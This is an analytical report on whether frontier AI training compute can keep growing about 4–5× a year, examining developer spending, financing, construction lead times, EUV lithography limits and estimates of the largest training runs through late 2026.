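The 80% level is arbitrary. Smaller developers, other companies running open-weight models, recommendation systems and scientific users also need accelerators, so the real ceiling could be well below 80%.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI, the two largest independent developers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the whole of 2026.

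It's harder to know how much compute this money bought. AI chips have typically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would turn OpenAI's 3× growth in spending into 3.9× growth in compute. But Epoch AI found that the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026. If OpenAI had paid 30% more for every unit of compute, its compute would have grown only 2.3×. Long contracts protect OpenAI from most of the increase, so the true figure is probably between 2.3× and 3.9×.

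New capacity was expensive. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI estimates to be about 280,000 H100e. This is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, whereas SemiAnalysis surveys in August 2025 found prices of $1.30 to $1.60 on long contracts. The terms may differ, but a threefold gap suggests that spare compute was already scarce, even though the five developers had not absorbed most of the world's supply.

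OpenAI's plans imply some slowing. The company forecast internally that its power capacity would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, its capacity would grow 2.5× a year, down from 3×. If chips also improved at the same pace as in 2024 and 2025, its computing power would grow about 3.4× a year.

The owners of the remaining compute also have their own plans for it. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from companies like these, which also have long contracts with other customers.

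Developers can get around this limit by renting compute from a rival. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for about $15 billion a year, more than twice its compute bill for 2025. The deal raised Anthropic's share of the world's compute without changing the combined share of the five developers. A leading developer could keep growing this way after the combined share has reached its limit. The largest training run needs only one developer with enough chips, so the dates in the table are better read as when developers must start taking compute from one another than as when growth ends for all of them.

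### What further growth would cost

Once developers' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow 4× a year only if the world's stock does, which requires chip sales to grow 4× a year too. If chips become 1.3× more cost-effective each year, spending would have to grow about 3.1× a year (4 ÷ 1.3). Josh You makes the weaker claim that capital expenditure would have to more than double each year.

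Josh You starts from perhaps $1 trillion of AI capital expenditure in 2027. If spending roughly tripled each year, it would reach about $3 trillion in 2028, $9.5 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030. Since $1 trillion is almost 1% of world output, $29 trillion is roughly a quarter of today's world economy.

The first year would be even harder. When a stock has grown 2.5× in a year, that year's sales make up 60% of it. Growing 4× the next year would require sales equal to 300% of the stock, or five times the previous year's sales. Spending would have to rise almost fourfold in one year.

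The largest cloud companies have recently increased their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, which lets chip sales grow only about 2.2× a year after price improvements. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that this spending would exceed the companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter. Faster growth would therefore depend on borrowing or other outside money.

The stock would keep growing for several years even if spending stayed flat, because the same money buys better chips each year. If spending froze after a year in which the stock grew 2.5×, the stock would grow about 1.8× the next year, then 1.6× and 1.5×.

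Nesov reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of a single training system. He compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which had about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, with a site in Abilene, Texas, planned to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. The peak speed of the largest system grows about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55× a year. Price-performance improves by only about 1.4× a year, so most of this growth comes from higher spending. A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and Nesov puts the Abilene system at $22 billion to $28 billion, an increase of 2.35× a year.

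At that rate, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach without a transformative commercial success. If spending per system levels off after 2028, the computing power of new systems grows only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4× a year.

Nesov describes this as 3.7 times slower, meaning that a given increase takes 3.7 times as long. A tenfold increase takes 1.8 years at 3.55× a year and 6.8 years at 1.4×. Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

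A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected a milder slowdown, of 2.8 times, because chip production might still grow 1.3× a year and chips improve 1.2× a year, for a combined 1.56×. The commenter also suggested that chip designers would have to accept lower profits once demand growth slowed. Nesov replied that removing those profits could cut the cost of a system by 60% at most, and only once. At 1.4× a year, that saves less than three years out of 22.

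Revenue is the main reason to expect spending to last longer than Nesov expected. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, after tripling in 2024 and more than quadrupling in 2025. Growth may have slowed somewhat during 2026, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

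According to You and Bye, such growth normally fades from 3× a year to 2×, then 1.5×, and finally 1.2× or 1.3×. If each step took a year, the two companies' revenue would still reach about $1.2 trillion in August 2030. On that path, a $140 billion training system in 2028 looks affordable, and even a $770 billion system in 2030 is conceivable if the company can pay for it over several years. But revenue on this scale couldn't support the tripling of worldwide spending that growth of 4× a year would eventually require.

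Lenders have also been willing to finance compute before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google TPU systems for Anthropic to lease. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. Another $15.2 billion was for data centres at five sites, and Google supported the rent payments.

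Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the deals are good evidence for that. But while most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75% interest, the part without it, which is also repaid after the rest, pays 8.5%. Lenders evidently see a real risk that Anthropic won't be able to pay.

The scale is also far below what would be needed under Josh You's calculation. The companies behind the TPU deal hope to finance more than 20 GW for frontier developers by 2028. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, this would cost about $760 billion over several years, whereas under You's calculation worldwide spending would have to reach about $3 trillion in 2028 alone.

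### Longer lead times

Edelman argues that investors don't know how much a far larger system would earn, so they are likely to scale up in steps of about tenfold, waiting for each step's models to reach customers before deciding on the next. If the lead time from planning a model to deploying it lengthens with each step, growth slows even when every step is profitable.

| What limits the developer | Compute investment | Lead time |
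|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | below $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Upgrading a chip factory takes two years because lithography machines and other equipment arrive 12 to 18 months after the order, and the manufacturer then has to install them and raise yields. A new factory takes longer because it also needs permits and construction.

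Edelman's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. A straight line through the midpoints of the table gives nearly the same answer, 1.0 to 1.2 years. But most of the support for a full year comes from the last row, which includes a new factory. Without the factory, the line rises by only nine or ten months per tenfold increase. That is closer to the eight months Edelman uses later in the article, when he says lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase. The article therefore contains two central estimates, 12 months and 8 months, and the difference depends largely on whether developers have to wait for new factories.

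Edelman estimates that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in about 5.3 years, in late 2030. Edelman expects longer lead times to delay this to around 2035.

A simple calculation from the stated rule gives a shorter delay. At 2.2× a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. The following table adds the extra lead time to each tenfold increase.

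| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Growth in compute investment | $1 trillion of compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2× a year | late 2030 |
| 4 months | 2.0× a year | mid-2031 |
| 8 months | 1.9× a year | start of 2032 |
| 1 year | 1.8× a year | late 2032 |

Each tenfold increase in compute would have to add more than two years for this approach to give 2035. Edelman's method lets delays accumulate as compute grows, which explains a later date, but 2035 still looks like the pessimistic end of the range that the table of lead times supports.

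The best-known counterexample is the first phase of Colossus, a site with more than 100,000 H100s that xAI completed in 122 days. Edelman puts the typical lead time for such a project at one to two years. Other developers have kept up the pace. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened in 2024, or about 3.3× a year.

This doesn't settle the matter, because many of the sites that opened by 2026 were already under way when Edelman wrote. Building data centres quickly also doesn't speed up chip factories. Edelman accepts that companies can shorten some delays, for example by applying for permits before they have funding, but doubts that this will be enough to avoid a slowdown.

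The spending figures are harder to reconcile with the argument. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2× a year when Edelman wrote and roughly tripled in 2026, when, according to the argument, longer lead times should have begun to slow it. Anthropic's lenders also committed money before they could see the returns. They are releasing it in about 16 stages as equipment is delivered, regardless of how much the previous systems have earned.

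The table's last row may also overstate the wait for any one developer. A chipmaker that expects strong demand from the whole industry can start a factory years before a particular developer needs its output. With worldwide AI spending approaching $1 trillion a year, factory lead times already affect the industry's total supply, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to wait for a new factory every time they plan a larger system.

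### Moving compute into training

The compute used in a developer's largest training run can keep growing at the same rate for a while after growth in the developer's total compute slows. Edelman estimated in 2025 that developers could keep increasing training compute 5× a year for another one to two years by giving more of their chips to training.

Developers could have more room to expand their largest runs. Suppose OpenAI started with a run on 100,000 H100s, about 6% of its compute at the end of 2025. If its total compute then grew 2.5× a year and the share used for its largest run doubled each year, that run could grow 5× a year for three years before it used half of the company's chips.

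That is a generous case, because the other chips are also in demand. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, whose share had been larger in 2024. Most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so OpenAI could enlarge its biggest run by doing fewer experiments, at the risk of missing better methods. If it took chips from inference, it would lose customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and revenue from those tokens pays for the next round of chips.

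## The view that lithography machines set the ceiling

Companies can buy more chips only if factories have the equipment to make them. In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel argued that EUV lithography machines will be the scarcest equipment by 2028 or 2029. He estimated that all the EUV machines in the world in 2030 could supply about 200 gigawatts (GW) of AI chips a year. For comparison, US data centres were due to add about 20 GW in 2026.

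Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, which sells data on chip factories and data centres, so he knows more than most outsiders but also has a commercial interest in the subject. When the host asked how many gigawatts Google would have by the end of 2027, he replied "Buy my data." Only paying customers can check his figures in detail.

His case rests on lead times. Packaging held back chip supply a few years ago, and power and data centres did so more recently, but companies can expand all of these fairly quickly. Amazon has built data centres in eight months, whereas a chip factory takes two to three years. The immediate shortages in 2026 are of N3 wafers and cleanroom space, but a factory that adds cleanroom space still needs EUV machines to put in it.

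### From machines to gigawatts

Patel starts with the wafers needed to fill one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. It takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers on the 5-nanometre process and 170,000 memory wafers.

An N3 wafer has about 70 patterned layers, and about 20 of them need EUV. Each EUV layer takes one pass, in which the machine exposes the whole wafer, so the N3 wafers need 1.1 million passes. Patel estimates a total of about 2 million passes for all the wafers. This implies roughly five passes per memory wafer, and memory accounts for about 40% of the total.

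He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

passes per machine per year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this up to 3.5. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines, and he expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That gives about 700 machines by 2030, enough for 200 GW a year (700 ÷ 3.5).

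The 200 GW figure assumes that every machine is used to make AI chips, which Patel says won't happen. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the 20 GW of 2026 would occupy about 70 machines, or a quarter of the fleet. Reaching 200 GW would therefore require a fleet about 2.5 times as large and a fourfold increase in AI's share of it. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers also need advanced chips, and Patel says elsewhere in the interview that almost no more capacity can be moved from phones and PCs to AI. If AI's share stayed at a quarter, the limit in 2030 would be 50 GW.

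Patel doesn't say how much computing power a gigawatt of Rubin chips provides, but his prices suggest 1.6 to 2.1 million H100e. Renting a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year. That would rent 1.6 to 2.1 million H100s at about $0.70 an hour, the price he would expect once Rubin ships in volume if chips were plentiful. The trend in efficiency gives a similar figure. Computing power per gigawatt rose from 0.69 million H100e with H100s to 1.21 million with GB200s, and another increase of the same proportion would bring it to 2.1 million.

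At 2 million H100e per gigawatt, 200 GW is 400 million H100e a year. Designers will sell about 32 million in 2026 if sales grow 2.5×. To reach 400 million in 2030, sales would then have to grow about 1.9× a year.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one of Patel's inputs at a time. Except in the rows that change AI's share, all machines serve AI.

| Input changed | GW a year in 2030 | Million H100e a year | Average annual growth from 2026 |
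|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 400 | 1.9× |
| 150 wafers an hour | 400 | 800 | 2.2× |
| 230 wafers an hour | 610 | 1,230 | 2.5× |
| 15 EUV passes per N3 wafer | 230 | 460 | 1.9× |
| 25 EUV passes per N3 wafer | 180 | 350 | 1.8× |
| AI gets half of the machines | 100 | 200 | 1.6× |
| AI gets a quarter of the machines | 50 | 100 | 1.3× |
| 4 million H100e per gigawatt, with no extra wafers | 200 | 800 | 2.2× |

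Throughput can raise the result most, and AI's share can lower it most. The number of EUV layers on a logic wafer matters much less, partly because so many of the EUV passes go to memory.

Detailed published criticism of the 200 GW figure is hard to find, but ASML's machine specifications suggest an obvious objection. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) lists the current EUV model at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. A successor due in early 2027 will process 260 an hour.

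Real factories don't reach these speeds. Older machines are slower, and even a new one sits idle when other equipment falls behind. Chipmakers may also expose each wafer for longer than the rating assumes. They are ordering new machines years in advance, which would make little sense if they could run their existing ones three times as fast. So 75 may be a reasonable average for today's fleet, but Patel doesn't explain how he got it, and his conclusion depends on it more than on any other figure.

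He says he ignored future gains in throughput to keep the calculation simple, which makes his estimate for 2030 too low. Chipmakers can also get these gains by upgrading machines they already have. In July 2026, ASML (2026) reported strong demand for such upgrades. Many are software, so they take little machine time to install and raise output immediately.

The wafer count is also hard to verify. A gigawatt powers about 480,000 GB200s, each with two large logic dies. If a wafer yields 41 good dies, as in the earlier example, those dies take about 23,000 wafers, less than half of Patel's 55,000. Nvidia is also moving its processors, switches and networking chips to N3, which could explain much of the difference. But if Rubin needed only half as many N3 wafers as Patel thinks, the limit would rise to about 275 GW.

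More computing power per watt raises the limit in H100e only if each wafer also provides more computing power. Suppose a new chip did the same work with the same amount of silicon and half the electricity. A gigawatt of these chips would need twice as many wafers, so the EUV fleet could supply half as many gigawatts but the same number of H100e. H100e is therefore a better unit than gigawatts for a limit set by chipmaking machines.

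### How fast ASML can expand

ASML is expanding somewhat faster than Patel expected. It shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and plans to make about 65 in 2026. In July, ASML (2026) said it planned to add 30% to its EUV capacity for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. These increases would bring output to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could reach Patel's forecast for the end of the decade about two years early.

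Demand is growing even faster. By July, ASML had almost all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and a large number for 2028. In October, ASML (2026) said its planned supply would not fully meet demand in either year. It was looking for ways to expand by more than 30% in 2028, and some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and even 2030.

ASML's orders have become harder to measure. ASML (2025) reported net bookings of €5.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025, including €3.6 billion for EUV machines according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary* (2026). In its results for the second and third quarters of 2026, ASML described its order book but didn't give a bookings figure.

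ASML has underestimated its growth before. In 2025 it forecast revenue of €44 billion to €60 billion for 2030, according to Quartr. Its revenue was €32.7 billion in 2025, and it now expects €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, which would reach the bottom of that range four years early. This suggests that ASML's current plans could also prove too low, though it doesn't mean that EUV output is four years ahead of schedule, because revenue also includes service, upgrades and older kinds of lithography machine.

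Patel attributes the slow expansion to the complexity of the machine, which has four main parts:

- Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source. It drops tiny beads of tin and hits each one with a laser three times. The first two pulses shape the tin and the third makes it emit EUV light.
- The German company Zeiss makes most of the optics. Each machine has about 18 mirrors, according to Patel, and a small defect or an error in curvature can ruin one. He guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss do this work.
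- A factory in Connecticut makes the stage that holds the photomask. It accelerates at about nine times the force of gravity while the machine scans the pattern onto the wafer.
- The stage that holds the wafer, which comes from Europe, moves just as fast in the opposite direction. The machine has to align each layer with the one below to within about 3 nanometres, so the error of any single part must usually be less than 1 nanometre.

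More than 10,000 suppliers contribute to these parts, directly or through other companies. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, then rebuilds and retests it, which takes many months.

Patel also blames the caution of semiconductor companies, which have lived through many booms and busts and tend to build less than their customers request. A chip designer plans for a little less than AI developers want, its suppliers plan for less still, and by the time the demand reaches a mirror maker, it looks much smaller. ASML's statements since July indicate that this has begun to change, as customers with long-term contracts of their own place orders further ahead.

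### Would the limit bind before 2030?

The answer depends on how fast chip sales grow. The table below assumes that sales keep growing 2.5× a year and that ASML makes 85 EUV machines in 2027 and 110 a year after that. It counts the machines in use at the start of each year, because a machine delivered late in the year contributes little to that year's chip sales.

One column uses Patel's inputs and 2 million H100e per gigawatt. The other adds two improvements after 2027. Computing power per wafer grows 1.35× a year, the rate Dean assumes per unit of chip area, and the average EUV machine gets 10% faster each year.

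| Year | AI chips sold (million H100e) | EUV machines | Share AI needs on Patel's inputs | Share AI needs with improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 81 | 340 | 42% | 42% |
| 2028 | 203 | 425 | 84% | 56% |
| 2029 | 508 | 535 | 166% | 75% |
| 2030 | 1,270 | 645 | 344% | 105% |

If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, EUV machines will probably start to limit them in 2029. With Patel's inputs, the date is 2028, because AI would need 84% of the machines and is unlikely to get that many. With better chips and faster machines, other users would have to give up some capacity in 2029, and in 2030 AI would need more machines than exist.

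Two things could prevent this. If the machines ran at 230 wafers an hour, AI would need only about half of them in 2029, even without better chips. And if growth in chip sales slowed to 1.7× a year after 2027, as Dean expects, AI would need less than 40% of the machines through 2030, given the same improvements. In that case some other shortage would have slowed growth first.

The computing power sold each year would keep growing after lithography machines began to limit chip supply. If AI's share of the machines stopped rising, it would grow about 1.8× a year, the product of growth in the number of machines (about 1.2× a year at the end of the decade), their speed (1.1×) and the computing power per wafer (1.35×).

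A limit that binds in 2028 or 2029 also has less effect on the training runs of 2030 because developers can still use chips sold earlier. If AI could get at most 60% of the machines, designers would, on Patel's inputs, have sold about 460 million H100e in total by the end of 2029, instead of about 845 million. A six-month run on the 5× trend from Grok 4 would need 27% of that total, compared with 14% without the limit, and a run on the 4× trend would need 9%, compared with 5%. With the improvements in the table, the 5× run would need 17%. On Patel's inputs, a lithography limit therefore makes growth of 5× a year much harder to sustain but leaves 4× within reach until 2030.

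### Older processes

Factories can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV by exposing some layers several times with older lithography machines. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that this could supply another 50 to 100 GW. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a third as many as the company's much newer B100. Some of the B100's advantage comes from better design, which engineers could apply to a new 7-nanometre chip.

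Dylan Patel agreed that this could happen if compute became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity. But he argued that peak speed understates the gap. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more inside a chip but only about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and about a tenth of that between racks. A 7-nanometre chip fits less computing power into each die, so a model has to spread over more chips and send more data across the slower links.

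As evidence, he said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run the DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 models about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper chips when each user gets 100 tokens a second. Peak speeds would suggest a gap of only two to three times. The example shows how much communication matters, but it's weak evidence about manufacturing processes because, as he acknowledged, Hopper and Blackwell use the same one. Nvidia got the improvement from design and networking, and could bring some of it to 7-nanometre chips. The comparison is also about inference, so the gap for training could be different.

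Capacity is a more serious obstacle. Dwarkesh Patel guessed that the world's 7-nanometre lines can process about 150,000 wafers a month. At 41 good dies per wafer, they could make about 74 million A100-sized chips a year if they made nothing else. At the A100's speed, these chips would add about 23 million H100e, or 11% of the sales projected for 2028. A design twice as fast would double that, still far too little to keep sales growing 2.5× a year.

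The new chips would also need HBM. Memory accounts for about 40% of the EUV passes in a gigawatt of Rubin chips, and moving the logic dies to an older process wouldn't reduce those passes.

### Fewer layers and higher prices

ASML also sells a newer type of EUV machine, called High-NA, that prints finer lines. One High-NA pass can replace several standard EUV passes. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel had begun using High-NA machines in high-volume production for some of its processors. But Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC does not plan to introduce High-NA until 2030 or 2031.

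Samsung's plan to use High-NA for memory in 2028 could help sooner. For now, however, the latest memory processes need more lithography, including more EUV, ASML said in July. If each memory wafer needed seven passes instead of five, Patel's limit would fall from 200 GW to about 170 GW.

Higher prices could bring more supply, and buyers can afford them. Patel estimates that the 3.5 machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs about $50 billion. The machines also last for years, so doubling their price would add at most a few per cent to the cost of AI compute. In the past, ASML raised prices no faster than it improved its machines. But it has now agreed new pricing with its main customers, and Tom's Hardware expects the full effect from 2028.

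The extra money would take years to affect the number of machines. If ASML kept expanding by 30% a year after 2028, it would make about 143 machines in 2029 and 186 in 2030, instead of 110 in each year. Chipmakers would have only 5% more machines at the start of 2030 than they otherwise would, and 14% more by the end of that year. The gap would keep widening, so most of the benefit would come after 2030.

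## How fast the largest training runs have grown

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, still shows training compute growing 5× a year since 2020, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. But the largest training run with a published compute estimate is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Developers may have trained much larger models since then without disclosing their size.

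### The record-setting runs

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | Model size and data published by OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Leaked details of the chips and run length |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | above 10²⁶ | Outside estimate, consistent with xAI's known hardware |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | probably somewhat less than Grok 4 | Rough guess from training cost |
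| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate, consistent with xAI's known hardware |

GPT-3 has the most reliable training-compute figure. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so training it took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

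Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, those chips would perform about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days. An estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations therefore implies about 31% utilisation, near the bottom of the usual 30% to 50% range.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok 3 as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI's Colossus site had 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the original site could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, and the enlarged one could perform 5 × 10²⁶ in about ten weeks. Some people have claimed that xAI completed a 10²⁷ FLOP run, but Transformer considers this dubious.

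From GPT-3 to Grok 4, record training compute grew about 4.2× a year, somewhat slower than Epoch AI's trend. The difference comes partly from the choice of models. Epoch AI fits its trend to language models that were among the five largest when released, whereas the table compares only record holders. GPT-3 was unusually large for 2020, so growth measured from it looks slower.

Both rates fall within Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Its fits to wider groups of models give similar rates of 4.4× a year since 2010 in one analysis and 4.1× a year from 2010 to May 2024 in another.

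Growth estimates for short periods are much less certain. Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4× a year between February 2022 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 11.8×. A slowdown that began in late 2025 would therefore be hard to detect, even if developers published the size of every run. It would also take time to change a trend fitted to all the data since 2020.

### Estimating the compute of closed models

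Epoch AI prefers to count operations, as in the GPT-3 calculation, but developers of closed models rarely publish the numbers this requires. When Epoch knows enough about the hardware, it uses the formula C = N × P × U × T instead.

If the hardware is also unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a closed model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. It used this method for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

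These estimates can be far off. Epoch AI's 90% range is a factor of 3 in either direction for estimates it labels "confident", a factor of 10 for "likely" ones, and a factor of 31 for "speculative" ones, which include GPT-4. If the leak is accurate, though, GPT-4's true figure can't be much more than three times the estimate, because a higher figure would have required the chips to run above their peak speed.

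An error in the compute estimate for one model affects the growth rate less when growth is measured over several years. Growth since GPT-3 was 5.3× a year if Grok 4 used three times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, and 3.4× a year if it used a third as much.

Training compute is harder to estimate for the closed models of 2026 than it was for GPT-4. Their developers now have several sites large enough for a frontier run, so knowing a company's hardware is no longer enough to identify the chips that trained a particular model. Test scores have also become a weaker guide, because a developer can now raise them with better training methods while using less compute, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5.

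Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November 2026 lists Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on its capability index. Neither Epoch's dashboard nor its summary of key findings gives a training-compute figure for either model. The summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but its entry for the largest data centre is out of date, so it may not include the newest compute estimates either.

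### What fivefold growth implied for 2026

If the record had grown 5× a year after Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in July 2026 and about 5 × 10²⁷ by the end of that year. Epoch AI's interval of 4× to 6× a year gives 2 to 3 × 10²⁷ in July and 4 to 7 × 10²⁷ by the end of December.

Developers had enough hardware for runs of this size. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, reached 690,000 H100 equivalents in late March 2026. At 20% of the chips' peak 8-bit throughput, the whole site could have completed a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by early July. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100 equivalents, could complete the run implied for the end of the year in about three and a half months.

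Cost was not a clear obstacle either. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, training costs grow 3.5× a year. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, so a run on that trend would have cost about $1.75 billion in mid-2026. That is about 4% of the $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute by the third quarter.

This makes a training run that keeps up with the trend possible, but it isn't evidence that one happened. In late 2025, Josh You told Transformer that he didn't expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would have taken the largest run's total training compute past 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2025. Reaching that level at the start of 2027 instead would mean growth of only 1.6× a year. But his forecast leaves out later stages of training, which could take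 the total well above 10²⁷ FLOP.

Another possible check is the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, assuming that the largest runs grew 4.6× a year. Its conservative scenario had about 10 and its aggressive one about 80. The count includes only notable models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, so a low count in 2027 could mean either that developers trained fewer large models or that they disclosed less about them.

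### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI trained each new whole-numbered GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the last, until it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less training compute than even GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

The explanation is a change in post-training, which refines a model after pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. They then found ways to get much more out of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces what works. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance.

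It gives an example with illustrative costs. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would produce a model about as good. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 on useful tasks such as coding while using much less compute for the final training run.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time and compute. RL requires many experiments and a large supply of good training tasks, and each experiment takes more compute on a larger model. Anthropic's models were also ahead at coding, which put OpenAI under pressure to release something soon. Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's reasoning from outside the company, but its explanation fits the chip shortage described earlier.

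The saving was easiest to achieve while post-training used little compute. If post-training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, tripling it adds only 2% to the total. Once the two stages are equal, tripling post-training doubles the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months.

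Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start growing again and GPT-6 to use more of it than GPT-4.5 did. The GPT-6 models now exist, but this prediction remains unconfirmed because there is no estimate of their training compute.

GPT-5 also shows a limitation of the 5× trend, which tracks the models trained with the most compute rather than the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of under 1.6× a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models.

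### What counts as one run

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes it harder to say where a training run begins and ends. A developer can pretrain one model, apply RL to it, release the result, and then apply more RL for the next release. In its forecast of model counts, Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as a single model, because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. If several releases share one pretrained model, adding the full pretraining compute to each release's total would count that compute several times.

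A developer may also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it's unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Depending on what is counted, the same year of work could be recorded as one very large run or several modest ones.

The total excludes experiments, although they use more compute than final runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025, including experiments and final runs. A run as expensive as Grok 4 would have taken about 6% of the 2025 budget. By these figures, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew about 1.8× in 2025, while the compute used in its flagship model's final run probably fell.

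Transformer cites an estimate that inference, or serving users, took 44% of OpenAI's compute, close to the even split between inference and research described earlier. If a final training run uses 6% of the remaining 56%, it takes about 3% of the company's compute over the year. Its share can be much larger while it is under way, because it lasts only a few months.

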